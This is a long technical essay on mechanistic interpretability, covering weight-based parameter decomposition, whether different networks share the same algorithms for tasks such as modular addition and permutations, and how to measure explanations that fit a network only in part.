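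The choice of test text raises another problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour in situations outside the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text may not predict them in those situations.

A more basic omission is attention, since these studies cover only neurons in MLP blocks. An attention head computes its attention weights from the dot products of query and key vectors. Leaving position encodings aside, rotating both sets of vectors in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so the argument for privileged axes does not apply to them. An account based on neurons would still need some other unit for attention.

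### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition, the second alternative, works on attention and MLP blocks alike. It splits a weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A weight matrix can be split into pieces in many ways, and parameter decomposition is designed to find the split that needs the fewest pieces per example on typical data. For instance, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) can be split by column, so that one piece outputs (3, 1) for each unit of the first input and the other outputs (1, 3) for each unit of the second. The same matrix can also be split so that one piece outputs (2, 2) for each unit of the inputs' sum and the other outputs (1, −1) for each unit of their difference.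 If only one input is active at a time, the first split needs one piece per example and the second needs two. If the inputs are always equal or opposite, the second split needs one piece and the first needs two.

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), was impractical. Each of its components took up as much memory as the entire network, and researchers had to specify in advance how many components would be active for each input. It also used gradients to estimate how much each component matters, and these estimates can be wrong.

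Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with the simple pieces above and trained a small network to predict each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays at full strength and a piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere from zero to full strength. The output has to stay close to the original network's for any random numbers drawn, the pieces have to add up to the original weights, and a penalty keeps importances low.

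They tested the method on toy models with known mechanisms. One compressed many rarely active inputs into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstructed them, so it had one true mechanism per input. Others performed several computations with too few neurons or spread a mechanism over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of them, including two harder models on which the older method struggled. These results show that the objective can find the right answer when there is one, which can't be tested on language models.

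### The largest model so far

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The new version, VPD, also uses gradient ascent to search for the combination of weakened pieces that changes the model's output the most. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss them. Removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important.

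This requirement also discourages a trivial decomposition with a separate piece for every training example. Each piece could reproduce the right output on its own example, but the other pieces would interfere when they were switched back on. VPD also penalizes pieces that are important for many inputs, to avoid combining unrelated mechanisms.

VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into pieces, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, 205 of them mattered for each token. The model's performance depended on how the researchers treated the rest:

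| Pieces used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. With only the pieces that supposedly matter, the model predicts as well as the original did 12% of the way through training.

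The pieces also failed the strictest version of their own test. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations of "unimportant" pieces, the predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, where zero means no difference. After 320 steps, they differed by 40.2, so some of these combinations matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too much to ask, because a thorough search can exploit faint interference from otherwise inactive circuits, but they expect that the method can do considerably better.

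Weight decomposition had more success with feature splitting. When the number of available components was varied from half to four times the original, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of active units grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. This suggests that the number of active components depends on the network rather than the researcher's settings, which sparse autoencoders have not achieved.

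Most attention components spanned several heads. In several heads at once, one component in the query weights and one in the key weights together made tokens attend to the text just before them. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Earlier researchers had attributed this behaviour to single "previous token heads", but the head was the wrong unit for describing it here.

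One case study shows how much an explanation can depend on how it is tested. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicted ">" with a probability of 55%. Only 14 pieces were needed to reproduce this answer with everything else switched off, but the graph of those pieces failed completely when the researchers allowed harmful combinations of the other pieces. They then built a larger graph to withstand such combinations. It included attention in the second of the model's four layers, and removing those attention pieces from the real model lowered the probability of ">" to 1.5%.

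Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, which is some evidence that the piece does what its description implies. However, they chose this task because a few pieces seemed to handle only that, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

### Complete, atomic and native

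Neurons and weight pieces can both be complete in a trivial sense. All the neurons in an MLP block together determine its output, and the weight pieces plus a small remainder add up to the original matrices. SAE features are not complete even in this sense, because they leave a reconstruction error. But like the full list of activations in the first section, a complete set explains nothing by itself. The important test is whether a short list is enough, and neither neurons nor weight pieces have passed it yet. Strong neuron activations don't account for some of the prediction and don't cover attention at all, while the important weight pieces cover attention but lose much of the model's performance.

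None of the units is reliably atomic either. A neuron can have several modes, and some weight pieces seemed to contribute to two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. Just as often, a unit may be smaller than the variable. B1 in the equality network needs two neurons, and a mechanism that rotates the circle of weekdays would need at least two weight pieces, since each piece responds to only one direction. Researchers can cluster pieces that work together, but then the clusters become the candidate variables, and their boundaries depend on the clustering method.

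Neurons have the best claim to be native units, since the network applies its nonlinear function only to them within the block. Weight pieces come second because any combination of them is a possible setting of the original network's weights, whereas a transcoder can compute functions that the original could not. But the network uses only the sum of the pieces, and the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) shows that the best split depends on which inputs are common. A decomposition trained on computer code could therefore divide the same weights differently from one trained on novels.

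## Whether different networks and tasks share the same variables

Finding the same variable in different networks, with the same effects, is evidence that it is more than an analyst's choice. If researchers' methods or data mostly determined which variables they found, the same ones would have little reason to turn up in other networks. The evidence isn't conclusive, since two networks may look alike only because researchers trained them on similar text or studied them with the same tool.

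Showing that two networks have similar activations is easier than showing that the same interventions work in both. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on two one-layer transformers with different random starting weights and found that the SAE features matched across the two better than the neurons did. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across models. Both studies matched units by when they are active, so they do not show whether changing the matched units would have the same effect in both networks.

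*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader claim that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of the world behind their data. Its main evidence is that better language models match vision models more closely in which items they represent as similar. Huh and colleagues measured this as the fraction of an item's nearest neighbours that two models share. The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they say it is unclear whether that means a strong match plus noise or a weak match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that similarity scores can rise just because networks are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence on global measures disappeared, but the overlap in nearest neighbours remained.

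Two networks could represent exactly the same items as similar and still use different algorithms. In modular addition, the best-studied example, networks can represent the inputs in nearly the same way but combine them differently.

### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). A network can do modular addition by placing each number on a circle and adding their angles.

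Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their cosines and sines are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). Two standard identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of its angle from this point. The right answer scores 1, but 2 o'clock scores almost as high, at 0.87. Adding the scores from a second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees, widens the gap. On that circle 2 o'clock scores −0.87, so its total is 0, while the right answer's total is 2 and no other hour gets more than 1.

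In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) concluded that a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 works this way, using five circles, each with its own frequency. If the account is right, the MLP's activations should contain the cosine and sine of the sum at these five frequencies, and the network should need no other frequencies. They found ten directions that matched the predicted functions, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

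### The clock and the pizza

The identities require multiplying a number that depends on one input by a number that depends on the other. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) held attention constant and found a different algorithm in networks trained to add modulo 59.

The "pizza" algorithm starts with the same circles but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is inside the circle at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The network then has to double this angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

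The two algorithms score a candidate *c* differently. With *w* as the angle per step, the formulas are

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 and 3 this is only 0.26, so the right answer gets a much lower score in the pizza algorithm than in the clock algorithm. The distance is zero for hours on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish them using one circle, even though their sums are 8 and 10.

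Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much the right answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*. They also compared how small changes to each input's embedding affect the scores, because the pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings.

| Measurement | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Learned attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
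| Variation in the score that the difference doesn't explain | high | low | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects | low | high | 33% | 99% |

They also removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza account predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The network with learned attention was always right with three circles, and its errors with one circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs. This is better evidence than the fit of the formulas, because the pizza account predicts which inputs will fail after an intervention.

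When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed learned attention into constant attention, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Small design choices can therefore change the algorithm a network uses for the same task. The two algorithms also don't cover every case, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

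The formulas alone are hard to tell apart. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each explains 81% of the variance in artificial scores generated by the other. The paper's networks, trained with several learning rules to add modulo 31, scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the first measurement in the table, which makes them more clock-like than the original clock on this test.

### Cosets in permutation tasks

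Modular addition is one example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements that can always be undone. Another is performing two permutations (reorderings) in sequence, which produces a third. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed a generalisation of the clock for all such tasks. The clock represents each number as a rotation, and the generalised version would represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices.

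In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup for permutations of five and six items. They concluded instead that the network sorts permutations into cosets, such as all those that move the fifth item to first place, and computes which cosets the result belongs to.

One kind of neuron helps to test whether two shuffles together move the fifth item to first place. This happens only if the first shuffle moves the item to some place *j* and the second moves whatever is in place *j* to first place. The neuron receives a number for each shuffle:

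| Place *j* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the fifth item to *j* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle moves the item in *j* to first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers cancel exactly when the places match. If the first shuffle moves the item to place 2 and the second takes its item from place 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second takes its item from place 1, the sum is 2 and the neuron fires, which rules out this coset. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify any permutation of five items.

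If the coset account is right, a neuron's input should take only a few values, one per coset, and Stander and colleagues found this pattern in almost every neuron. They also tested the circuit with causal experiments modelled on those of Geiger and colleagues. Both groups studied the same small networks on a task whose mathematics is well understood, so their disagreement is worrying for anyone who hopes that careful researchers will converge on the same variables. Stander and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

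### One algorithm or a coarser description

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and cosets are all versions of one abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders for divisors with no common factor jointly determine the number, provided it is smaller than the divisors' product. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding separately modulo 7 and modulo 13.

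This doesn't work directly for a prime such as 59 or 113, which has no smaller factors except 1. McCracken and colleagues solve this by letting the remainders be approximate. A cosine wave that repeats 11 times over the numbers 0 to 65 has exactly the same value at 0, 6, 12 and 18, which all have remainder 0 when divided by 6. If the wave repeats 11 times over 67 numbers instead, its values at those points are 1, 0.996, 0.98 and 0.96. The numbers no longer form a coset, but a neuron that follows the wave responds to them almost equally. Each frequency provides one approximate remainder, and several together identify the answer.

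The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For addition modulo 59, the paper's formula gives at least a 50% chance that, with ten random frequencies, the right answer beats every other by half the maximum score. Sixteen frequencies are enough for a modulus ten times as large. In experiments, McCracken and colleagues found logarithmic growth in clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs. They also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. When adding modulo 66, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. One-layer networks without learned embeddings don't follow the logarithmic rule. The number of frequencies they use is about half the modulus, and the researchers don't know why.

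These results support a shared template, but the template is less detailed than the accounts it is meant to unify. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that very different clock and pizza circuits can carry out the template. It contains a variable for each approximate remainder but none for the midpoint's distance from the centre, so it doesn't predict which inputs a pizza network gets wrong when researchers remove all but one circle. The link to permutations is weaker still, because the paper did not test the many groups that are more complex than modular addition but simpler than full permutation groups.

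In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) make the stronger claim that all the networks they studied are versions of one geometry, and that the original clock does not occur naturally. They studied networks adding modulo 59 and analysed the inputs to all neurons with the same frequency together. In both the clock and the pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation, and the points formed the filled disc that averaging the two embeddings produces. A network that received the embeddings side by side kept them separate, which took four dimensions. The disc is a linear projection of this four-dimensional shape, which is their reason for treating the networks as versions of one geometry.

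That conclusion seems too strong. In the group's own comparison of hundreds of networks, those with learned attention still differed greatly from those with constant attention in how symmetrically the two inputs affect the scores. Some neurons in networks with learned attention also contained a multiplied term of the kind the clock algorithm requires, and the clock-like scores in *Grokking Can Be Steered* are hard to explain if every network uses the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do show that the two types of network are much more alike in their first layer than Zhong and colleagues had thought.

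Networks that use the same algorithm may also have different variables. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts. One network may have a circle with frequency 14 that another lacks, even though both add angles. Each neuron tends to settle on one frequency, but Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, found an exception when training a single neuron.

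Two tasks can also look unrelated because researchers describe them in the wrong coordinates. Earlier work on modular multiplication found a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture disappears when each number is written as a power of a fixed base. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Their product is 3⁶, which is 1, so multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo 6. In these coordinates, a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 uses a few circles to add the exponents, as networks trained on modular addition do with the numbers themselves.

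### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All these comparisons required someone to write down the algorithms first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* addresses only whether two networks have the same interpretation, whatever it is. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every possible network, so the paper uses an approximate test called Congruity. To compare networks A and B, researchers

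1. find the circuit for the task in A and change parts of A outside it, which gives a variant that should have the same interpretation;
2. check whether the variant's activations are more similar to A's or to B's, where activations count as similar if a linear map can turn one set into the other;
3. do the same starting from B, and repeat with many variants.

If A and B share an interpretation, a variant of A should be closer to A than to B only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If variants are always closer to the network they came from, the score is 0.

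The paper calibrated the test on networks whose algorithms were known. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. There were six hand-written algorithms, each with 100 implementations. Four sorted the list first, and two counted to find duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely related two algorithms are.

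For the indirect object task, earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Where congruity is high, researchers could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. Within GPT-2, next-token prediction and part-of-speech identification had a score of 0.48, with higher scores for tokens that depend mainly on syntax, such as closing brackets.

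The test still depends on finding the right circuit, and searches can return many different circuits for one behaviour. It also depends on how much the variants differ from the original. If they barely differ, they will always be closest to the original, and even two networks with the same algorithm will score near 0.

### One adder for several tasks

*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and only later converting 14 to February. The model doesn't use the clock algorithm, even though it represents months and weekdays on circles.

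The paper used DAS to find where the model stores each quantity. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps could control the starting month or weekday and the number to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while accuracy for the answer reached 100%. The same change occurred at that layer for weekdays, hours and plain addition. The circle for the answer did not appear until layers 22 to 25, too late to have produced the answer.

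Swapping activations between tasks is a more direct test. If the tasks share variables, copying the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three cyclic tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Copying from the question about August into an addition problem should give 14. In over 60% of these reverse swaps, the model gave the predicted number or one exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month.

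These swaps distinguish the ordinary sum from the month it stands for. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but copying them into addition problems produced different numbers. The swaps also recovered the correct sum for some month questions that the model got wrong, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases, the model had added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month.

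In all four tasks, the model represents the sum with waves whose periods suit base ten, including 2, 5 and 10. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, compute these waves in each task. The researchers could also change the answers to calendar questions using directions learned only from plain addition, but they had to amplify the directions tenfold, so other parts of the model probably matter too.

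A variable found in a language model on one task can predict the effects of interventions on another task, which is some of the best evidence that the variable is more than an analyst's choice.

### Across languages and architectures

Variables for grammar also carry over between tasks, though less completely. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied fifteen languages in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They used DAS to find a single direction that controls a grammatical choice in one language, such as "is" or "are" after "The man near the cabinet", then tested whether it controls the same choice in other languages. They did this for verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions in which an object has moved to the front.

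Directions from one language changed the grammar of other languages significantly more than they affected two controls. One control used unrelated words as the possible answers, and the other used different grammatical constructions. The directions also mostly worked when the researchers replaced the expected words with new ones, which is evidence that they don't merely link translations such as "is" and "è".

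Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax, at all nine sentence positions analyzed. Model size had no significant effect of its own, although Boguraev and colleagues had expected smaller models to share more because they have less room for separate mechanisms. The gradual decline with syntactic distance suggests that sharing a variable may be a matter of degree. Two languages could have directions that overlap without being identical, in which case an intervention would work in both but better in one.

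*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* looks for sharing in how networks combine information. A plain sum of word vectors can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", so a network needs some way to record which word has which role. The paper's proposal is to multiply a vector for each word (the filler) by a vector for its role, add the products, and apply a linear map:

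E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. For example, suppose the numbers 1 and 3 represent the letters A and C, and the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the roles "first" and "second". Without the final linear map, CA is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC is (1, 3).

The researchers fitted this equation to each network's activations, then replaced those activations with the equation's output and ran the rest of the network. Behavior stayed almost the same in MLPs, recurrent networks and transformers trained to manipulate lists, and in seven language models from different developers. Editing a role also had the predicted effect. After the researchers moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the input had been "the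 doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as a subject when the fitting data contained it only in other roles.

The networks probably combine words and roles systematically, because a separate variable for every combination of word and role would not explain that last result. But the researchers chose the roles for each task and fitted new vectors for each network, so the networks could share this way of combining variables while differing in which roles and fillers they represent.

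## Explanations that hold only in part

Few proposed variables fit their network exactly. Even the best algorithm for Alpaca's price task passed only 90% of swaps. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret such scores. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm may be mostly right, or it may be a misleading account that happens to agree with the network much of the time.

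### Measuring the error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, relax the condition for an exact transformation, so that the network's translated state and the algorithm's state can differ by a limited amount. They choose a distance d between states of the algorithm and require

d(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i))) ≤ α

for every input and every intervention i that ω covers. If α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

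This α describes the worst case. When some inputs are more likely than others, one can instead average the distance over inputs, or take the probability that it reaches some threshold β. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the error of a swap is one minus the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer:

| Measure | Small error everywhere | Total failure on 15% |
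|---|---|---|
| Error on each swap | 0.15 on all | 0 on 85%, 1 on 15% |
| Average score (1 minus error) | 85% | 85% |
| Worst error | 0.15 | 1 |
| Swaps with an error of at least 0.5 | 0% | 15% |
| Swaps with an error of at least 0.1 | 100% | 15% |
| IIA | 100% | 85% |

Someone who relies on the first explanation is never far wrong, while someone who relies on the second is sometimes completely wrong.

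Geiger and colleagues allow still more freedom by letting researchers choose how to compare two states, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarise the results. IIA is one such choice, and Geiger and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the situation. Saulus and colleagues use a similar definition to prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the error bound for their learned factors falls in proportion to the training loss.

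The worst case is not always relevant. Beckers and colleagues point out that one could bring a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody who adjusts a thermostat intends this. They therefore also define a version that weights the low-level ways of carrying out an intervention by their likelihood.

An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. Suppose a network adds whole numbers, and the proposed algorithm rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. We compare its output with the true sum, also rounded down to a multiple of ten. For 14 + 23, both are 30. For 17 + 25, the algorithm gives 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. If all last digits are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, but the algorithm is exactly right in 55% of cases and off by 10 in the other 45%, when the last digits produce a carry.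 Including a variable for the carry would remove every error.

### Sorting inputs into buckets

In the rounding example, the failures reveal the missing variable. Li, Tan and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026). An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), had looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap between two members succeeds. Pîslar and colleagues consider this requirement too strict, because a single failed swap breaks up a set.

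Li and colleagues' main example is a small GPT-2 model that they trained on strings of six symbols. It has to output "true" if (o1 and o2) or o3 holds. Here o1 means that the third and fifth symbols differ, o2 that the first and last differ, and o3 that the second and fourth are the same. The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that failed swaps count against the explanation and not against the network's ability.
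2. Pick a high-level variable and find a location where it fits better than chance but imperfectly. Li and colleagues began with only the final answer, and found a location in layer 7 where it had an IIA of about 78%.
3. Treat each input as a point, and connect two points if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs have a connection. Finding the largest one exactly is impractical, so the program starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds others one at a time.
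4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the buckets reflect a real distinction, and the properties it relies on help to describe that distinction.

In the main bucket, o1 and o2 were never both true, so the answer depended only on o3. This suggests that the location held o3 and not the full answer. A rough calculation supports this, assuming the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time. If o3 is true in the source, the swap gives the predicted answer, "true", whatever the base. If o3 is false in the source, the swap gives the predicted answer only when base and source agree on whether o1 and o2 both hold, which happens 62.5% of the time. Overall, the swap should give the predicted answer 81% of the time, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured.

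The missing distinction was therefore "o1 and o2", which was added as a new variable, o4. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found one location where o4 fitted almost perfectly and an earlier one where it fitted only partly. Bucketing the inputs at the earlier location separated them by o1, so o4 was split into o1 and o2. The resulting algorithm was (o1 and o2) or o3, rather than (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3), which gives the same answers.

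Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the algorithm from scratch, since they began with only the answer. But they had designed the task and could label every input with the values of o1, o2 and o3, so they already had the variables they needed to describe the buckets. On a natural task, someone would have to notice what distinguishes the buckets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a structured search within a given task, and that they have mostly tried it on explanations with one variable.

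The second example used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a pretrained language model. The prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer using the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs had a connection, but the main bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. The explanation had an IIA of 90% on new inputs that a classifier selected using only the position. With a classifier that used SAE features, the IIA was 98%, so position is probably not the only difference between inputs where the explanation holds and inputs where it fails. The method reproduced a pattern that earlier researchers had found by hand, but it does not show what the model does with the middle statements.

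The third example shows why each bucket needs a baseline. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that encodes a city's language separately from its country or continent. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within each of two buckets, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. Within each bucket, the base and the source have the same answer, so a swap that did nothing would also succeed. The high scores are therefore not evidence that the explanation holds for English and Spanish. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace does not faithfully represent language in general. By contrast, the main bucket in the logic task contained inputs with both answers, so success there is more informative.

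### Combining several causal models

Once researchers know where one explanation fits, they can use a different one elsewhere. Pîslar and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately. By layer 11, it could find only the total. Between those layers, the separate numbers and the partial sums all fitted imperfectly. X + Y fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because information from X can reach the position of Y, but information from the later Z cannot.

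A combined model divides the inputs into groups and assigns a causal model to each. For example, it might add X and Y first if X is at most 3, add Y and Z first if X is from 4 to 6, and otherwise compute the total in one step. Its intermediate variable is then 7 for the input 2, 5, 4 and 6 for the input 5, 2, 4. Pîslar and colleagues call the one-step model trivial because it passes every swap test without explaining how the network computes the total. They measure a combined model's strength by the share of inputs it assigns to non-trivial models.

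There is a trade-off between strength and accuracy. To balance them, Pîslar and colleagues set a minimum IIA and use a program to assign as many inputs as possible to each candidate without going below it. They tested this on the addition task and on a second task with 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". With the minimum at 100%, single models in one comparison covered at most half of the expressions, while a combination covered 75%. In another comparison, single models covered less than half and a combination covered 88%. With the minimum at 80%, every model covered all the inputs. The same single model can therefore be described as fully accurate on half the inputs or at least 80% accurate on all of them.

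Combining models makes it easier to fit the data, so a high score is weaker evidence for the explanation. If every input had its own group, no swap could fail, because the group would contain no other input to swap with. The groups therefore need a short description that also works for new inputs. Li and colleagues test for this with their classifier, whereas Pîslar and colleagues build their groups directly from the swap results.

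### Merging states that have different effects

Some explanations fail because one high-level variable merges low-level states that have different effects, as total cholesterol does with LDL and HDL. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, study how to reason with such variables despite this problem.

In one example, two companies sell three insurance plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2. An analyst merges plans 1 and 2 because both are cheap. The effect of giving someone "a cheap plan" is then ambiguous, because the success rate could be either 90% or 10%.

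Xia and Bareinboim treat the lost detail as random. When the first company sells a cheap plan, it is plan 1 in 80% of cases, so the chance of a successful claim is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company sells the two plans in the opposite proportions, so the chance is 0.26. The simpler model must therefore include an arrow from the company to the claim's success. In the detailed model, the company affects the claim's success only through the plan, so the extra arrow comes from merging the two plans.

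The same thing can happen in a network. In the hand-built equality network with three shapes, B1 = 0 merges mismatches of different sizes, which is harmless only because of the weights of −0.99. Without those weights, if the second pair were a pentagon and a square, setting B1 to 0 using the values for another pentagon and square would give "true", but using the values for a pentagon and a triangle would give "false". A researcher who knew only that B1 was 0 could at best predict how often each answer occurs.

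Xia and Bareinboim argue that lossy variables can still be worth using because they make a system easier to analyse and understand. But the figure of 0.74 holds only while the first company sells the same mix of plans. Similarly, the success rate of swaps on one set of prompts may not hold for prompts that produce the merged states in different proportions.

### Comparing lengths with rough cues

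In the experiments by Sasaki and colleagues, no single clean variable seems to explain how language models compare lengths. The correct rule is to add two differences, using base-10 logarithms:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r is the number and s is the size of the unit in metres. The first length is greater if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is longer. For 900 cm and 1.2 m, it is 2.88 − 2 = 0.88, so 900 cm is longer. In both cases the first length has the bigger number and the second has the bigger unit. A model that used only these two cues would give the same answer both times and get one of them wrong.

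Qwen3-4B-Base makes errors of this kind. It was right every time when the margin was between 1 and 2 in either direction, but only 75% to 79% of the time when the margin was within 0.2 of zero. Mistakes were most common when the differences in number and unit nearly cancelled out. The model seems to weigh several cues, which works well when they agree.

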